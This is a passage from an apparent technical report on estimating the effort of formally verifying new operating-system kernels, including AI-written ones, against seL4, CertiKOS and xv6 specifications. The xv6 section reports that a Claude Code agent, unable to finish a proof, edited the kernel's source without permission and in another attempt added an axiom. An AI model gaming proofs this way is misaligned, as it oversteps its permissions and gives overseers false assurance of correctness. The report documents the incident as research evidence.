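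The seL4 team's analysis of worst-case response times is also based on the binary, so it has to be repeated. In 2014, this still involved working out some loop bounds by hand.

### Adopting or replacing the executable specification

A candidate's author can choose between three ways of reaching the abstract specification:

| Route | Kept from the two refinement proofs | New proof | Freedom of design |
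|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt seL4's executable specification | The whole first step, with the invariants of both specifications | Refinement to the code | Small |
| Write a new executable specification | The abstract invariants | Both refinement steps | Large |
| Prove the code directly against the abstract specification | The abstract invariants | One larger refinement proof | Large |

All three lead to the same final theorem, so the grader can leave the choice to the author.

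Adopting seL4's executable specification preserves the most proof. However, it is deterministic except for the behavior of the hardware, so the candidate must make the same scheduling decisions as seL4. The specification also prescribes seL4's lists and queues and limits each capability to 64 bits, though the candidate's code can arrange those bits differently.

In *Mind the Gap*, Winwood, Klein and colleagues show how closely seL4's code follows the executable specification. One of their examples is `cteMove`, which moves a capability from one table entry to another. The specification and the C code make almost the same updates in the same order. The main difference is that the specification checks every pointer for null before using it, while the C code omits the check for the source and destination entries. The proof has to show that the pointers to these two entries are never null.

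This closeness reduced the work needed for the C proof. The executable specification contains assertions, which are conditions that must be true at a given point. The first refinement step proves that none of them ever fails, so the C proof can assume them all. This let the seL4 team avoid proving any invariants on the C code.

Code can depart from the executable specification, but this requires extra proof. seL4's "fastpath" is a separate 287-line implementation of the most common message transfers. When a program replies to one message and waits for the next, the ordinary code finishes the reply before it looks up the capability for the wait. The fastpath does all its checks first, so Klein and colleagues had to prove that the reply can't change the result of the later lookup. The whole proof took about five person-months and 5,913 lines, even though the fastpath uses the same data structures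 as the rest of seL4.

Changing how a data structure is used can take more work. The seL4 team redesigned the scheduler so that its queue of ready threads never contains a blocked thread. The redesign affected nearly every place where the kernel uses the scheduler and added an invariant about the whole kernel. Proving it took nine person-months. An author who adopted the executable specification and then replaced its main data structures could quickly lose the work they expected to save.

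For a kernel with its own design, a new executable specification looks like the best option. It lets the author prove the difficult invariants before dealing with pointers and machine integers. Klein and colleagues found this more convenient than proving the invariants on the C code. Proving the code directly avoids writing another specification (seL4's takes 13,000 lines of Isabelle), but the author must then deal with the invariants, pointers and machine integers in one proof.

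### What the original proofs cost

The table uses Klein and colleagues' 2009 figures to split the work of the first refinement step into invariants, which took 80%, and everything else.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Frameworks, libraries and proof tools | 9 |
| Abstract to executable specification: invariants | about 6.4 |
| Abstract to executable specification: matching the operations | about 1.6 |
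| Executable specification to C | about 3 |
| Total proof effort | about 20 |

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and its abstract specification took four person-months. The proof work took 20 person-years, of which 11 were specific to seL4. Klein and colleagues expected that proving a new kernel correct with the same method would take 6 person-years instead of 11, or 8 including the design and writing of the kernel.

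Invariants also explain why some small changes to seL4 took so much work to verify. After the first refinement step, the team added reply capabilities, each of which lets a program answer a message once and disappears after use. The change affected less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year to verify, or 17% of the original proof effort.

The proofs were difficult because the kernel creates and deletes reply capabilities in the middle of message transfers. Both operations are safe only if many conditions hold, and the team now had to prove those conditions in new places. Some turned out to be false there, so the team had to write special proofs or change existing invariants, which then had to be proved again for the whole kernel.

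By contrast, a new system call combining a short sequence of existing ones took a day to design and implement and less than a person-week to verify, according to the 2009 account. It didn't interact with the rest of the kernel in a complicated way. The number of invariants a candidate's design disturbs is therefore a better guide to proof effort than the number of lines that differ from seL4.

The size of the statements matters too. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) found in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* that proof size grows roughly with the square of statement size, so a statement twice as long would typically have a proof about four times as long. The finding covers 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and the Archive of Formal Proofs, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*.

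Estimating the size of a new proof from the old ratio of proof to code is risky. seL4's two refinement proofs had about 165,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 19 to one. microkerneldude's *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) points out that comparing such ratios makes sense only if proof size grows in proportion to code size. A kernel half the size of seL4 might need much less than half the proof.

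The same finding is a reason for the author to keep the state relation simple, since a complicated one can lengthen the statements about every operation. Under the quadratic rule, splitting a statement into two independent halves cuts the total proof size by half, because each half needs a proof a quarter as long as the original. Kernel invariants are often hard to split this way because they connect data in several parts of the kernel.

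### A rough estimate for one candidate

Suppose a candidate kernel is written in C for 32-bit ARM and is about the size of seL4. It provides seL4's interface with its own data structures, and its author writes a new executable specification. The figures below are in person-years and are calculated from the 2009 numbers. The calculation treats every invariant as having taken the same effort, so the 6.4 person-years spent on invariants are divided in the ratio 75 to 80.

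| Part | Original effort | Kept | Still to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and tools | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Abstract invariants | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Executable invariants | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Matching abstract and executable operations | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Refinement to C | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 20.0 | 12.1 | 7.9 |

Klein and colleagues expected experience to reduce the effort from 11 person-years to 6. The same proportional reduction would bring 7.9 person-years down to about 4.3. If the author adopted seL4's executable specification instead, only the C refinement would remain, which would take about 1.6 person-years.

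Keeping the abstract specification saves about 1.7 of the 6 person-years expected for a new kernel. Reusing the proofs about it saves more. The proofs of integrity, confidentiality and the link to capDL together took 45 person-months, or nearly four person-years, and a candidate kernel that refines the deterministic version of the specification gets all three without further proof about the specification.

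The smaller saving could easily disappear. If an awkward state relation made the statements 18% longer, the proofs would be about 39% longer under the quadratic rule, and the estimate would rise from 4.3 person-years back to 6. This calculation applies a finding about single lemmas to a whole project and assumes that effort grows with proof length, so it shows only how sensitive the estimate is. One design feature as disruptive as reply capabilities would add another person-year.

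Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, notes that people using a proof assistant never know how close they are to finishing. A minor lemma may turn out to need an extra condition, which they must then carry through every theorem that depends on it. All these figures are for human experts, and AI systems are already changing how much effort proofs take.

### Replacing one layer of CertiKOS

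In CertiKOS, someone can replace the code of one layer and leave the rest of the kernel alone. Suppose the new code is a different implementation of the thread queue and still satisfies the list interface:

| Proof | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Layers below the queue | Kept | They don't depend on code above them |
| Queue code against its intermediate specification | Redone | The code is new |
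| Intermediate specification against the list interface | Kept if the new code still fits that specification, otherwise redone | It describes linked records |
| Layers above the queue | Kept | They rely only on the list interface |
| Refinement for the whole kernel | Kept once the new layer's proof is in place | The linking rule combines the layers |
| Security proof at the system-call interface | Kept if the new state relation preserves what each observer can see | A faulty relation could hide a leak |

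Gu and colleagues' line counts for the original queue module allow a rough estimate of the proof work required. If the module's code proof and simulation proof correspond to the second and third rows of the table, new code with the same linked records would need about 2,800 lines of new proof, and a ring buffer would need about 6,500. Both figures are calculated from the old line counts and assume that the new proofs are as long as the old ones.

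Invariants about the queue's hidden variables are confined to the queue's layer, whereas in seL4 the author of a new scheduler queue may have to prove the queue's invariants for every kernel operation.

The saving depends on the interface staying the same. For the stack-based page allocator, the author would have to write a new interface that lets the allocator return any free page, and then check the proof of every layer that uses it. Proofs that don't rely on which page is returned might need few changes. But the new interface would not be deterministic unless it described the order of the stack, and CertiKOS's proof method depends on determinism.

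## Estimating the work from earlier reimplementations

The estimate of 4.3 person-years for a new kernel's proof comes from scaling down the effort that seL4's original proof took. Several projects have since rewritten all or part of a verified kernel and proved the new version correct. These projects provide a check on the estimate and show how often people who had a finished specification chose not to change it.

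### CertiKOS and Komodo on RISC-V

The closest case is from 2019, when Nelson and colleagues ported two verified systems to RISC-V and verified them again with Serval. The first was the single-processor CertiKOS, which ran on x86 and which Costanzo and colleagues had proved secure in Rocq. The second was Komodo, a security monitor for ARM. A security monitor is a small privileged program that protects enclaves, whose memory even the operating system can't read. Komodo's developers had written it in a structured form of assembly and proved it correct with Dafny, a tool that passes proof obligations to a solver.

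The team had the original designs, code and specifications, and it included Ronghui Gu, one of CertiKOS's developers. They still changed both interfaces:

| System and call | Original | Port | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertiKOS, `spawn` | Loads a program file into the new process | Creates a nearly empty process | The specification and the code disagreed about memory use |
| CertiKOS, `spawn` | The kernel picks the new process's number | The parent picks it | The number revealed how many children the parent had |
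| Komodo, `InitL3PTable` | Does not exist | Adds a third-level page table | RISC-V page tables have three levels, Komodo's ARM ones two |
| Komodo, `MapSecure` and `MapInsecure` | Take a virtual address | Take a page table and the index of an entry | The monitor avoids searching three levels |
| Komodo, attestation and dynamic memory | Present | Absent | The port began from a C prototype that lacked them |

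The first change to `spawn` removed a mismatch between CertiKOS's specification and its code. Loading a program file uses memory, but in the specification loading has no effect and doesn't count toward the process's memory use. The developers didn't catch this in the original proof because they had assumed that the loading code was correct. Describing the file format would have complicated the specification, so Nelson and colleagues moved loading into a library outside the kernel.

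The second change closed a covert channel, a path along which information can leak without the kernel's designers intending it. Each CertiKOS process owns a fixed range of N numbers for its children, and the kernel hands them out in order:

`child's number = N × parent's number + children so far + 1`

With N = 3, process 2 owns the numbers 7, 8 and 9. A child that learns it is number 9 knows its parent had already created two others. CertiKOS's security theorem permits this leak because it doesn't restrict what flows from a parent to a child when the child is created. In the port, the parent requests a number, and the call fails if the parent doesn't own it.

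Nelson and colleagues also rewrote the specifications in Rosette, a language for automated reasoning. Serval's specifications may use only true-or-false values, fixed-width numbers, unspecified functions and statements about finite sets, so that a solver can handle the formulas. The team found it hard to specify a whole system at once, so they first specified the C code that handles calls and checked it in LLVM, the compiler's intermediate language. They then extended the specification to cover the assembly and boot code and checked the final binary. Grading against a fixed specification doesn't allow this approach, because the specification grew alongside the proof.

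### The security theorem that did not fit

Serval could not express the original security theorems of either system. CertiKOS's theorem is about what one process can learn from the others. Suppose process 1 gives up the processor, processes 2 and 3 run for a while, and process 1 then resumes. The theorem treats the whole sequence as one action of process 1:

`yield(1→2); op2*; yield(2→3); op3*; yield(3→1)`

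The star means any number of operations, including none. If two system states look the same to process 1 before such an action, the theorem guarantees that they look the same to it afterwards. Serval evaluates every path through a piece of code, so it can't handle a sequence with no maximum length.

CertiKOS's developers had proved their theorem from three properties of single operations, and Serval can express those:

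1. If process 1 performs an operation from two states that look the same to it, the resulting states look the same to it.
2. If another process performs an operation, process 1 sees no change.
3. If another process hands the processor to process 1 from two states that look the same to process 1, the resulting states look the same to it.

Together they imply the full theorem by induction. Nelson and colleagues proved all three for their port, but the induction has to happen outside Serval. They also proved a second set of security properties, taken from an earlier framework called Nickel. This second set exposed the leak through process numbers.

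Komodo's developers had published no such single-step properties, so the port of Komodo has only a proof of Nickel's. The two security specifications exclude different bugs. For example, Komodo's permits a monitor call that overwrites an enclave's memory with zeros, while the one proved for the port forbids it, as does Komodo's functional specification. Nelson and colleagues thought the reverse might hold for other bugs, and wrote that they had no simple answer to which bugs each specification prevents. A grader who translates a target to suit a tool can likewise end up with a theorem that resembles the original and no clear account of how the two differ.

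### What four person-weeks bought

Each port took about four person-weeks, including verification. The sizes are in lines, and the proof times are in seconds on a desktop processor.

| | CertiKOS port | Komodo port |
|---|---|---|
| Code, in C and assembly | 1,988 | 2,310 |
| Abstraction function and invariant | 438 | 439 |
| Functional specification | 124 | 445 |
| Safety properties | 297 | 578 |
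| Time for the refinement proof | 92 to 138 | 275 to 309 |
| Time for the safety proof | 33 | 477 |

The range of refinement times covers three compiler optimisation levels. The team wrote 859 lines in total to verify CertiKOS, while the original has roughly 200,000 lines of specification and proof. If a grader had supplied the functional specification and the safety properties, the candidate's author would have needed to write only the 438 lines that connect the code to them. The result also covers the boot code and the compiled binary.

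These figures understate the effort of grading because they leave out the work of building the tools. Nelson and colleagues spent a year trying to extend older verifiers before they switched to Rosette. While verifying the CertiKOS port, they also had to extend Serval with a set of shortcuts for systems code. Without these shortcuts, neither refinement proof finished within two hours. The shortcuts also worked for Komodo, where one further addition, which took less than a day, brought verification times for optimised binaries close to those for unoptimised ones.

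The systems are also much simpler than seL4. Nelson and colleagues describe CertiKOS's interface as three calls that create a process, report its remaining quota and yield the processor. Processes can't exchange messages, and the kernel never reclaims memory. Every loop has a fixed bound, which Serval requires. A revocation in seL4 may have to delete thousands of capabilities, so a kernel with seL4's interface would need either a different verification method or a redesign that splits such work into bounded pieces. That redesign would change the interface, so the kernel would fail against seL4's specification.

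### Why the specifications changed

Nobody was grading Nelson and colleagues' kernels, so they had no reason to keep the specifications unchanged. Their changes show what was inconvenient about the original specifications, but only some of those inconveniences would cause problems for a grader.

The changes to Komodo's page tables were due to the hardware, so a candidate kernel written for the processor that the specification describes would not need them. The security theorems were restated because of the tool's limits, so an author working in the specification's own proof assistant would not need to restate them.

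The changes to `spawn` are more worrying because they correct faults that would affect any candidate. A kernel that loads programs itself and correctly accounts for the memory this uses would violate CertiKOS's specification, unless the grader also assumed that loading is correct. A kernel that closes the leak by letting parent processes choose process numbers would also violate it. To pass, an AI system would have to reproduce both faults. The grader could instead issue a corrected version of the specification, but should do so before any candidate is submitted.

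The ported CertiKOS would probably fail against the original specification even if `spawn` had stayed the same. CertiKOS isolates processes with page tables, while the port gives each process one contiguous block of memory the size of its quota and isolates it with a RISC-V feature that restricts access to physical memory. Processes manage their own page tables. Existing programs still run after recompilation, with help from a library. But the kernel no longer controls the page maps that the specification describes, and it has no page faults to charge against a process's quota. A sensible design for new hardware can therefore keep a system's programs working without meeting its specification.

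### seL4's second implementation of message passing

The seL4 fast path, hand-optimised code for common message transfers, changed the kernel's implementation but not its specification. On Klein and colleagues' ARM test board, sending a message and waiting for the answer took 220 processor cycles in the kernel with the fast path and 1,522 without it.

The first half of the fast path checks whether the request is simple. The receiver must already be waiting and have a high enough priority to run at once. The message must also fit in the processor's registers and carry no capabilities. If any check fails, the ordinary code handles the request from the start. Otherwise, the second half performs the transfer.

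Klein and colleagues proved the fast path correct in two steps. They wrote an executable specification of the fast path directly in Isabelle and showed that the C code implements it. Then they showed that this new specification refines the old executable specification of the whole kernel. They call this step "sideways" refinement because both specifications are equally detailed. The old proof already connects the old executable specification to the abstract one, so they didn't have to change it.

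The sideways step was difficult mostly because the fast path updates the same data as the ordinary code but in a different order, so the two states match at few points. One remedy is to swap neighbouring operations until the orders agree, proving that each swap is harmless. Klein and colleagues found the swaps tedious to manage, so they split each specification into three programs that run roughly in parallel. One handles the registers of the two threads, another the scheduler's data, and the third everything else. They then had to prove only three equivalences, one for each pair of matching programs. The same technique could help with a candidate kernel that performs seL4's operations in a different order.

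One experienced engineer spent five months on the fast path's 287 lines of C, or about 57 lines per person-month. This was slightly slower than the 66 lines per person-month for the seL4-specific part of the original proof, even though the frameworks, invariants and data structures were already in place. At the engineer's rate, the proof for a kernel of seL4's size would take 12.6 person-years, about three times the estimate of 4.3.

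This comparison is rough. The fast path contains the longest unbroken blocks of C in the whole proof, and few kernels consist mainly of such code. But the fast path can pass every unusual case to the ordinary code, while a new kernel has to handle errors, revocation and object creation itself. Klein and colleagues judged the fast path proof slightly harder than their earlier ones but of the same order of complexity. So 4.3 person-years looks optimistic for human experts, because that figure assumes that experience with the first proof would nearly halve the effort.

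Optimised code can also reduce a candidate's assurance. In 2014, the tool that compares seL4's C functions with their compiled versions could not handle the fast path, because the compiler had merged special processor instructions into it that the processor model didn't include.

### seL4 on other processors

Porting seL4 changes the specification as well as the code. Programs on seL4 build their own page tables from untyped memory, and Heiser (2026), in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics*, describes the kernel's address spaces as a thin wrapper around the hardware-defined page tables. The layout of the tables is therefore visible to programs, as it was in Komodo, so virtual memory belongs to the processor-specific part of the specification, which each port has to replace.

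The proofs lagged behind the ports to new architectures. In 2014 the kernel ran on x86, but Klein and colleagues had verified only the versions for two generations of 32-bit ARM. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* now lists functional correctness for 64-bit x86 and for ARM with its virtualization extensions. For 64-bit RISC-V, it also lists the security properties and the proof about compiled code. The confidentiality proof for 64-bit ARM was still unfinished in March 2026, and Heiser expected it by the middle of the year.

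No published figure turned up for how much specification and proof these versions share, and the total size of the proofs doesn't show it either. Klein and colleagues counted 480,000 lines of Isabelle in 2014, when only 32-bit ARM had been verified. If each of the four later variants had needed a functional correctness proof as long as the first, at about 200,000 lines, the total would now be 1.28 million. Heiser puts the actual total at "well over a million", which fits equally well with very little sharing or with a lot of sharing plus the proofs for features added since.

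The ports are more useful for estimating the work of changing a specification than the work of grading a kernel. A port keeps the kernel's design and much of its code and replaces the parts that depend on the processor, whereas a candidate kernel has a new design but the same processor and specification. The new version of seL4 for real-time systems is closer to a candidate kernel because its scheduler was redesigned, but its system calls also changed. Heiser reported in March 2026 that this version was still unverified, with the proof due in 2027.

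### Rust rewrites of seL4

A faithful rewrite of seL4 in another language would be an almost ideal first candidate. It would offer the same system calls, and if it also kept the data structures that the executable specification prescribes, its author could reuse the whole first refinement step. For a kernel in C, reusing that step would leave about 1.6 person-years of work by the earlier estimate, or more at the fast path's rate. A Rust kernel would also need a formal account of Rust in Isabelle.

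Several projects have written seL4-like kernels in Rust. The most direct is reL4, a rewrite of seL4 itself. Its developers' notes, rel4team's *seL4 oskit crate 实现*, describe a library for building operating system services on top of the kernel. The library manages interrupts, memory and capabilities, and the developers call its interface improvised and in need of careful design. The software index ecosyste.ms lists another project, rux, as a hobbyist microkernel with capabilities similar to seL4's. The last recorded change to rux was in December 2019.

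The newest of these kernels departs furthest from seL4's interface. *safeL4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a microkernel that shares one address space and one processor mode with the programs it protects. Isolation comes from Rust's type system. Safe Rust code can't forge a reference to an object, so a reference can serve as a capability. Ordinary references can't be revoked and don't record where they came from, so safeL4 adds a derivation tree.

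On a Raspberry Pi, accessing a kernel object in seL4 takes 379 cycles, 139 of them for switching the processor's mode. Programs inside safeL4's shared address space don't need that switch, and Xu and colleagues report that safeL4's basic operations are on average 1.9 times as fast as seL4's. But these programs must be written entirely in safe Rust, and they call the kernel as they would call any function, whereas seL4's specification describes arbitrary machine code that enters the kernel through a system call. Although safeL4 borrows seL4's ideas about authority, it could not be graded against seL4's specification without a new definition of a user program.

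Five web searches and three preprint searches in October 2026 found no proof about any Rust rewrite of seL4. In Xu and colleagues' comparison of Rust-based systems, only Atmosphere has machine-checked proofs of functional correctness, and they show that it meets its own specification.

### The search for a direct precedent

Broader searches found no complete kernel, in any language, that independent authors had written and then proved against the unchanged specification of seL4 or CertiKOS. One may still exist, because companies don't always publish such work, and a web search can easily miss a thesis or a project documented mainly in Chinese, as reL4's notes are.

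The lack of a precedent reflects incentives more than the feasibility of the proof. seL4 is open source and free to use, so until recently anyone able to spend several person-years on such a proof had little reason to spend them on a second kernel that behaves like the first. When people did put in the effort, they wanted something new from the kernel, such as a different processor or better scheduling, and they changed the specification to get it. Without a precedent, every estimate of the work, including the range from 4.3 to 12.6 person-years, extrapolates from projects that differ from grading in some important way.

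## Getting AI systems to write the kernel and its proof

AI systems may greatly lower these estimates. The evidence comes from projects that each attempted half of the task. In one, AI agents wrote and tested a new operating system but proved nothing about it. In the others, AI systems wrote proofs about existing code.

### Writing the kernel

*OSFoundry*'s operating system, SpecOS, is a new implementation of xv6, the kernel that Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified. Its 259 modules include the kernel, device drivers and user libraries. The agents generated about 13,000 lines of C from about 8,000 lines of specification, and the result boots in an emulator and passes all 70 functional tests.

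Each module's specification describes what its operations do, what the module requires from other modules and guarantees to them, and which locks protect its data. An agent can therefore write one module without reading the whole system, much as a programmer could with CertiKOS's layer interfaces. But these specifications are in structured English with some type annotations, so no proof assistant can check the code against them.

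Some of the specifications also deliberately prescribe an algorithm. A basic specification of a page allocator might only require that it hand out a free page and later take it back. A more detailed one might require a separate list of free pages for each processor core, so that cores rarely wait for one another. A kernel with one shared list would do the same job more slowly, but it would violate the detailed specification.

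When a build, test or review revealed a mismatch, the agents revised the specification as well as the code. This is sensible during development, but the finished code then agrees with a specification they had partly changed to fit it. A grader using a fixed specification would have counted some of those mismatches as failures.

Later, the agents gave SpecOS a faster page allocator, faster pipes (channels between programs), and a version of `fork` (the call that duplicates a process) that copies memory only when a program changes it. The best of these changes improved performance by a factor of 4.41. The changes should affect only speed, so a good specification would accept the versions before and after each one. A refinement proof could establish that both versions behave correctly, which tests can only suggest.

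The original xv6 is a working kernel that students extend in their coursework, yet Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof uncovered 11 bugs that ordinary use had missed, some of which could crash the kernel. SpecOS may have inherited some of these bugs, or have others of its own, and still pass its 70 tests.

### Proving theorems that people had already proved

seL4's repository contains tens of thousands of theorems with known proofs, so researchers use it to test AI provers. They remove the human proof of a theorem, ask an AI system for a new one, and let Isabelle check it.

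An early benchmark of this kind, Selene, tested GPT-4 on 340 theorems, most of them fairly easy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, tested their own model, AutoReal-Prover, on 660 theorems. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, used three sets totaling 3,044 theorems, some of which were no longer valid.

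| System | Choice of theorems | Help with each theorem | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on Selene | A filtered sample | The files that the theorem depends on | 27.06% |
| AutoReal-Prover | Every theorem in one file from each of ten proof categories | The definitions and lemmas that the human proof used | 51.67% |
| He and colleagues' tree search | Two random sets, and one from parts of the repository left out of training | Isabelle's response to every step | 77.6% |

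These scores are hard to compare. The figure for Selene is the one Zhang and colleagues cite, but He and colleagues put it at 20%. When He and colleagues applied Selene's method to their own theorems with the newer GPT-4o, it proved only 5.6% of them.

AutoReal-Prover is a small language model that Zhang and colleagues trained on about 200,000 steps from other seL4 proofs, each with an explanation. It writes a whole proof without feedback from Isabelle along the way. A theorem counts as proved if any of up to 256 attempts is accepted. With five attempts per theorem, the model proved 37.12% of the theorems.

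The model proved 39 of 101 theorems from the two refinement proofs, compared with 57 of 105 theorems about the abstract specification's invariants. The refinement theorems matter most for grading, because the author of a kernel with its own design has to redo those proofs but can keep the ones about invariants. The proofs the model found were short, averaging about two steps each.

Without the definitions and lemmas from the human proofs, its success rate on the 105 invariant theorems fell from 54.29% to 22.86%. A new kernel has no human proof to take them from.

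The system by He et al. builds a proof step by step. At each point, a small model suggests 128 possible next steps, and Isabelle tries them. If Isabelle rejects a step, the system tries similar lemma names or other proof commands. It also discards any goal for which an automatic tool finds a counterexample, and continues from the most promising of the remaining goals. If the search fails, Isabelle's automatic prover, Sledgehammer, tries to prove the most promising goals. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3% of the theorems.

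Similar theorems in the training data probably explain part of the system's success. It proved 89.0% of the theorems in a random test set, where the model had often trained on theorems from the same part of the repository. It proved 69.8% in a second set, taken from parts of the repository that were excluded from training. Sledgehammer did about equally well on both sets (39.5% and 40.9%), so the theorems in the second set are probably not much harder in themselves.

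Long proofs remain difficult. The published totals imply that human proofs average about three lines for the theorems the system proved and about 16 for those it failed to prove. It proved only about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs are longer than ten lines. He and colleagues estimate that the system would save 79.8% of the human effort, but that estimate weights every theorem equally. The theorems it proved account for only 36.2% of the lines of human proof.

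### What the benchmarks supply

In all these tests, someone has already decided what to prove. The statement is nearly always true, since a human proof exists, and it is usually small enough to prove in a few steps. For example, one of He and colleagues' theorems concerns an operation that swaps two capabilities. If the kernel's memory contains no dangling references before the swap, it contains none afterwards. The human proof takes three steps, because it can use an existing lemma about writing a single capability. (Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 still failed to find a proof, even after several rounds of error messages from Isabelle.)

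The dataset from He et al. contains more than 29,000 seL4 theorems. But someone writing a new kernel starts with one large theorem and has to work out which smaller theorems are needed to prove it. Many of those smaller theorems concern invariants that nobody has written down yet.

Suppose a new kernel has 64 threads and keeps the ready ones in a ring buffer with 64 slots. An AI system has to prove that adding a thread never overwrites another. It might reason as follows:

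1. The addition is safe only if the buffer has a free slot.
2. Since there are only 64 threads, a slot must be free if no thread is in the buffer twice and the new thread isn't in it yet. "No thread appears twice" therefore becomes an invariant.
3. To show that the new thread isn't in the buffer yet, the system has to connect the buffer with the thread records. It adds the invariant that a thread is in the buffer exactly when its record has the status "ready".
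4. Every operation that changes a thread's status must now preserve this invariant, including message transfer and the deletion of a thread.

A benchmark would supply both invariants and ask for a proof about one operation, and that proof might take only a few lines. Without the invariants, the system has to discover that it needs them, and if it guesses slightly wrong, it may have to redo many proofs. The tasks that researchers made from Atmosphere and NRKernel also supply the original definitions, so they test the same narrower skill of writing a proof when the definitions are given.

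### The xv6 proof

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's work on xv6 is better evidence about new code, because no earlier proof of xv6 supplied the invariants. Working with Claude Code agents, they took 102 days, including the time to build MachCSL, a framework for this kind of proof. If both worked on it every day, that is less than one person-year. Human experts working against seL4's specification would need an estimated 4.3 to 12.6 person-years.

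xv6 has about three-quarters as many lines as seL4 had in 2009, and in some ways it is harder to verify. It runs on several cores, takes interrupts while the kernel is working, and has a file system that must survive power failures. On the other hand, the proof doesn't show that one process can't learn another's secrets, or that the system ever responds. The comparison also leaves out the cost of running the agents.

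The proof uses RISC-V International's formal model of a processor core. Kaashoek and Zeldovich combined eight copies of this model with models of shared memory, a disk, serial ports and power failures. Cores and devices can act in any order, even between two stages of the same instruction, and the power can fail at any time.

Nobody could check all these orders separately, so the proof uses concurrent separation logic, which gives each piece of memory an owner. Suppose a function takes a lock, adds 1 to a shared counter and releases the lock. Taking the lock gives the function ownership of the counter. No other core can then read or change it, so the proof can treat the addition as if nothing else were running. The function must give up ownership when it releases the lock. A general theorem in MachCSL then combines these local proofs into a claim about every possible order of events.

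Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved their theorem about the compiled kernel, so they didn't have to trust the compiler. This required a very detailed proof, with about 180 lines for each of the kernel's 8,725 instructions. In one place, the compiler had replaced a division by 360 with a shift and a multiplication by a 64-bit constant, and the proof had to show that the result is the same. A small edit to the source code can also change addresses throughout the compiled kernel and break many proofs. The agents repaired these proofs without much help, which would be useful to a candidate's author who keeps fixing bugs.

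### What the two authors had to design

Kaashoek and Zeldovich gave the agents guidance as well as the theorem. They planned the framework in detail and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate layers, abstractions and specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

The proof about xv6's disk log shows what this involved. xv6 first writes the disk changes of each system call to a log, so that a power failure can't leave a change half finished. The log is small, so each call may add only a limited number of disk blocks. At first, the proof counted every write. But a call that deletes a file may update the same block of the free-block map several times, and the log stores that block only once. The authors therefore changed the proof to track the set of blocks each call had written.

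This still wasn't enough for a call that looks up a long path such as `/a/../b/../c/../d/..`. If another process deletes each directory during the lookup, the lookup may have to finish each deletion and write to the log each time, so the number of writes grows with the length of the path. These writes can't exceed the limit, because the process that deleted the directory has already put the same block in the log. Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked the agent to count blocks across calls, and it then completed the proof.

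Some proofs failed because xv6 was wrong. It followed `..` out of a deleted directory and let programs create new names inside one. This bug could crash the kernel, and the authors found it when the agents couldn't prove a condition about looking up files.

The agents also tried to avoid difficulties by changing the problem. A bug in another function kept one agent from proving that `ialloc`, which reserves a record for a new file, was correct. In one attempt, the agent edited xv6's source code to make the proof succeed. The authors noticed because the agent had no permission to change the official repository. In another attempt, it added an axiom, which showed up in an automatic report of the theorem's assumptions.

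The xv6 project started with existing code and needed a new specification, which is the reverse of the grading task. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could therefore choose what to specify. For example, their system-call specifications don't support proofs about programs that keep using a file after its deletion. They also left the exact text of the kernel's own debugging messages unspecified, because it didn't matter for their goal. Someone writing a candidate kernel can't leave out awkward cases that the fixed specification covers, but can change the code much more freely. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wanted to verify the existing xv6, and apart from fixing bugs they made only a few minor changes to it.

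### Holding another kernel to the xv6 theorem

The final theorem describes which text may appear on the console, given what the user types. The examples in the table come from Kaashoek and Zeldovich:

| Events | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The system prints `init: starting sh` and a prompt, the user types `echo foo`, and the system prints `foo` | Allowed |
| The system prints `init: starting sh` and then `init: exec sh failed` | Allowed |
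| The user types `echo foo`, and the system prints `bar` | Forbidden |
| The user saves a file, restarts the machine and displays the file, and the system prints the saved text | Allowed |
| The user overwrites the shell program, and the system prints anything at all, even after a restart | Left open |

This description doesn't mention xv6's data structures, so a grader could apply it to another kernel. SpecOS is an obvious candidate because it reimplements xv6 for the same type of processor. The grader would keep the hardware model and the definition of allowed output, and replace the compiled kernel and the disk image with SpecOS's. SpecOS would have to print exactly the same messages as xv6. All of SpecOS's kernel code would also need new proofs, although MachCSL's rules for individual instructions would still apply. If SpecOS can run xv6's user programs, the existing proofs about those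 programs might be reusable too.

But the console theorem is a poor target on its own. The table's second row shows that the system may fail to start its shell, so a program that printed those two lines and then did nothing forever would pass, even if it had no processes or files. A program that printed nothing would also pass, because the theorem restricts what the system may print but doesn't require any output. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that one can run xv6 in an emulator and see that it responds. A grader could likewise combine the proof with tests like SpecOS's. The tests would show that the kernel does something useful, and the proof would rule out wrong output in the cases it covers.

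The theorem also guarantees little about unverified programs. A user can run one in xv6's sandbox, but the theorem then allows any console output until the next restart. A separate part of the proof shows that xv6's kernel still protects itself from that program, but this part refers to xv6's own invariants, so another kernel would need its own version.

The specifications of xv6's system calls would make a stronger target. They describe what a process can observe, such as its registers, memory, open files and current directory, and leave out the page table and the core the process runs on. This hides some of xv6's design choices. For example, xv6 can delay allocating memory for a new page until a program first touches it. In the specification, the page contains zeros from the start, so a kernel that allocated the memory immediately would also satisfy it.

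Other choices remain visible. For example, a successful `read` from a file must return as many bytes as it can. Brun and colleagues' specification has the same restriction. When a program duplicates a file descriptor (the number it uses for an open file), the kernel must choose the lowest free number. Unix programs rely on this rule, so it is a reasonable requirement for any Unix-like kernel.

The system-call specifications have a weakness similar to the console theorem's. The rules for `fork` and for duplicating a descriptor let the call fail under any conditions, as long as it leaves everything unchanged. A kernel that always refused both calls would satisfy these rules. A grader would have to add rules for when a call must succeed.

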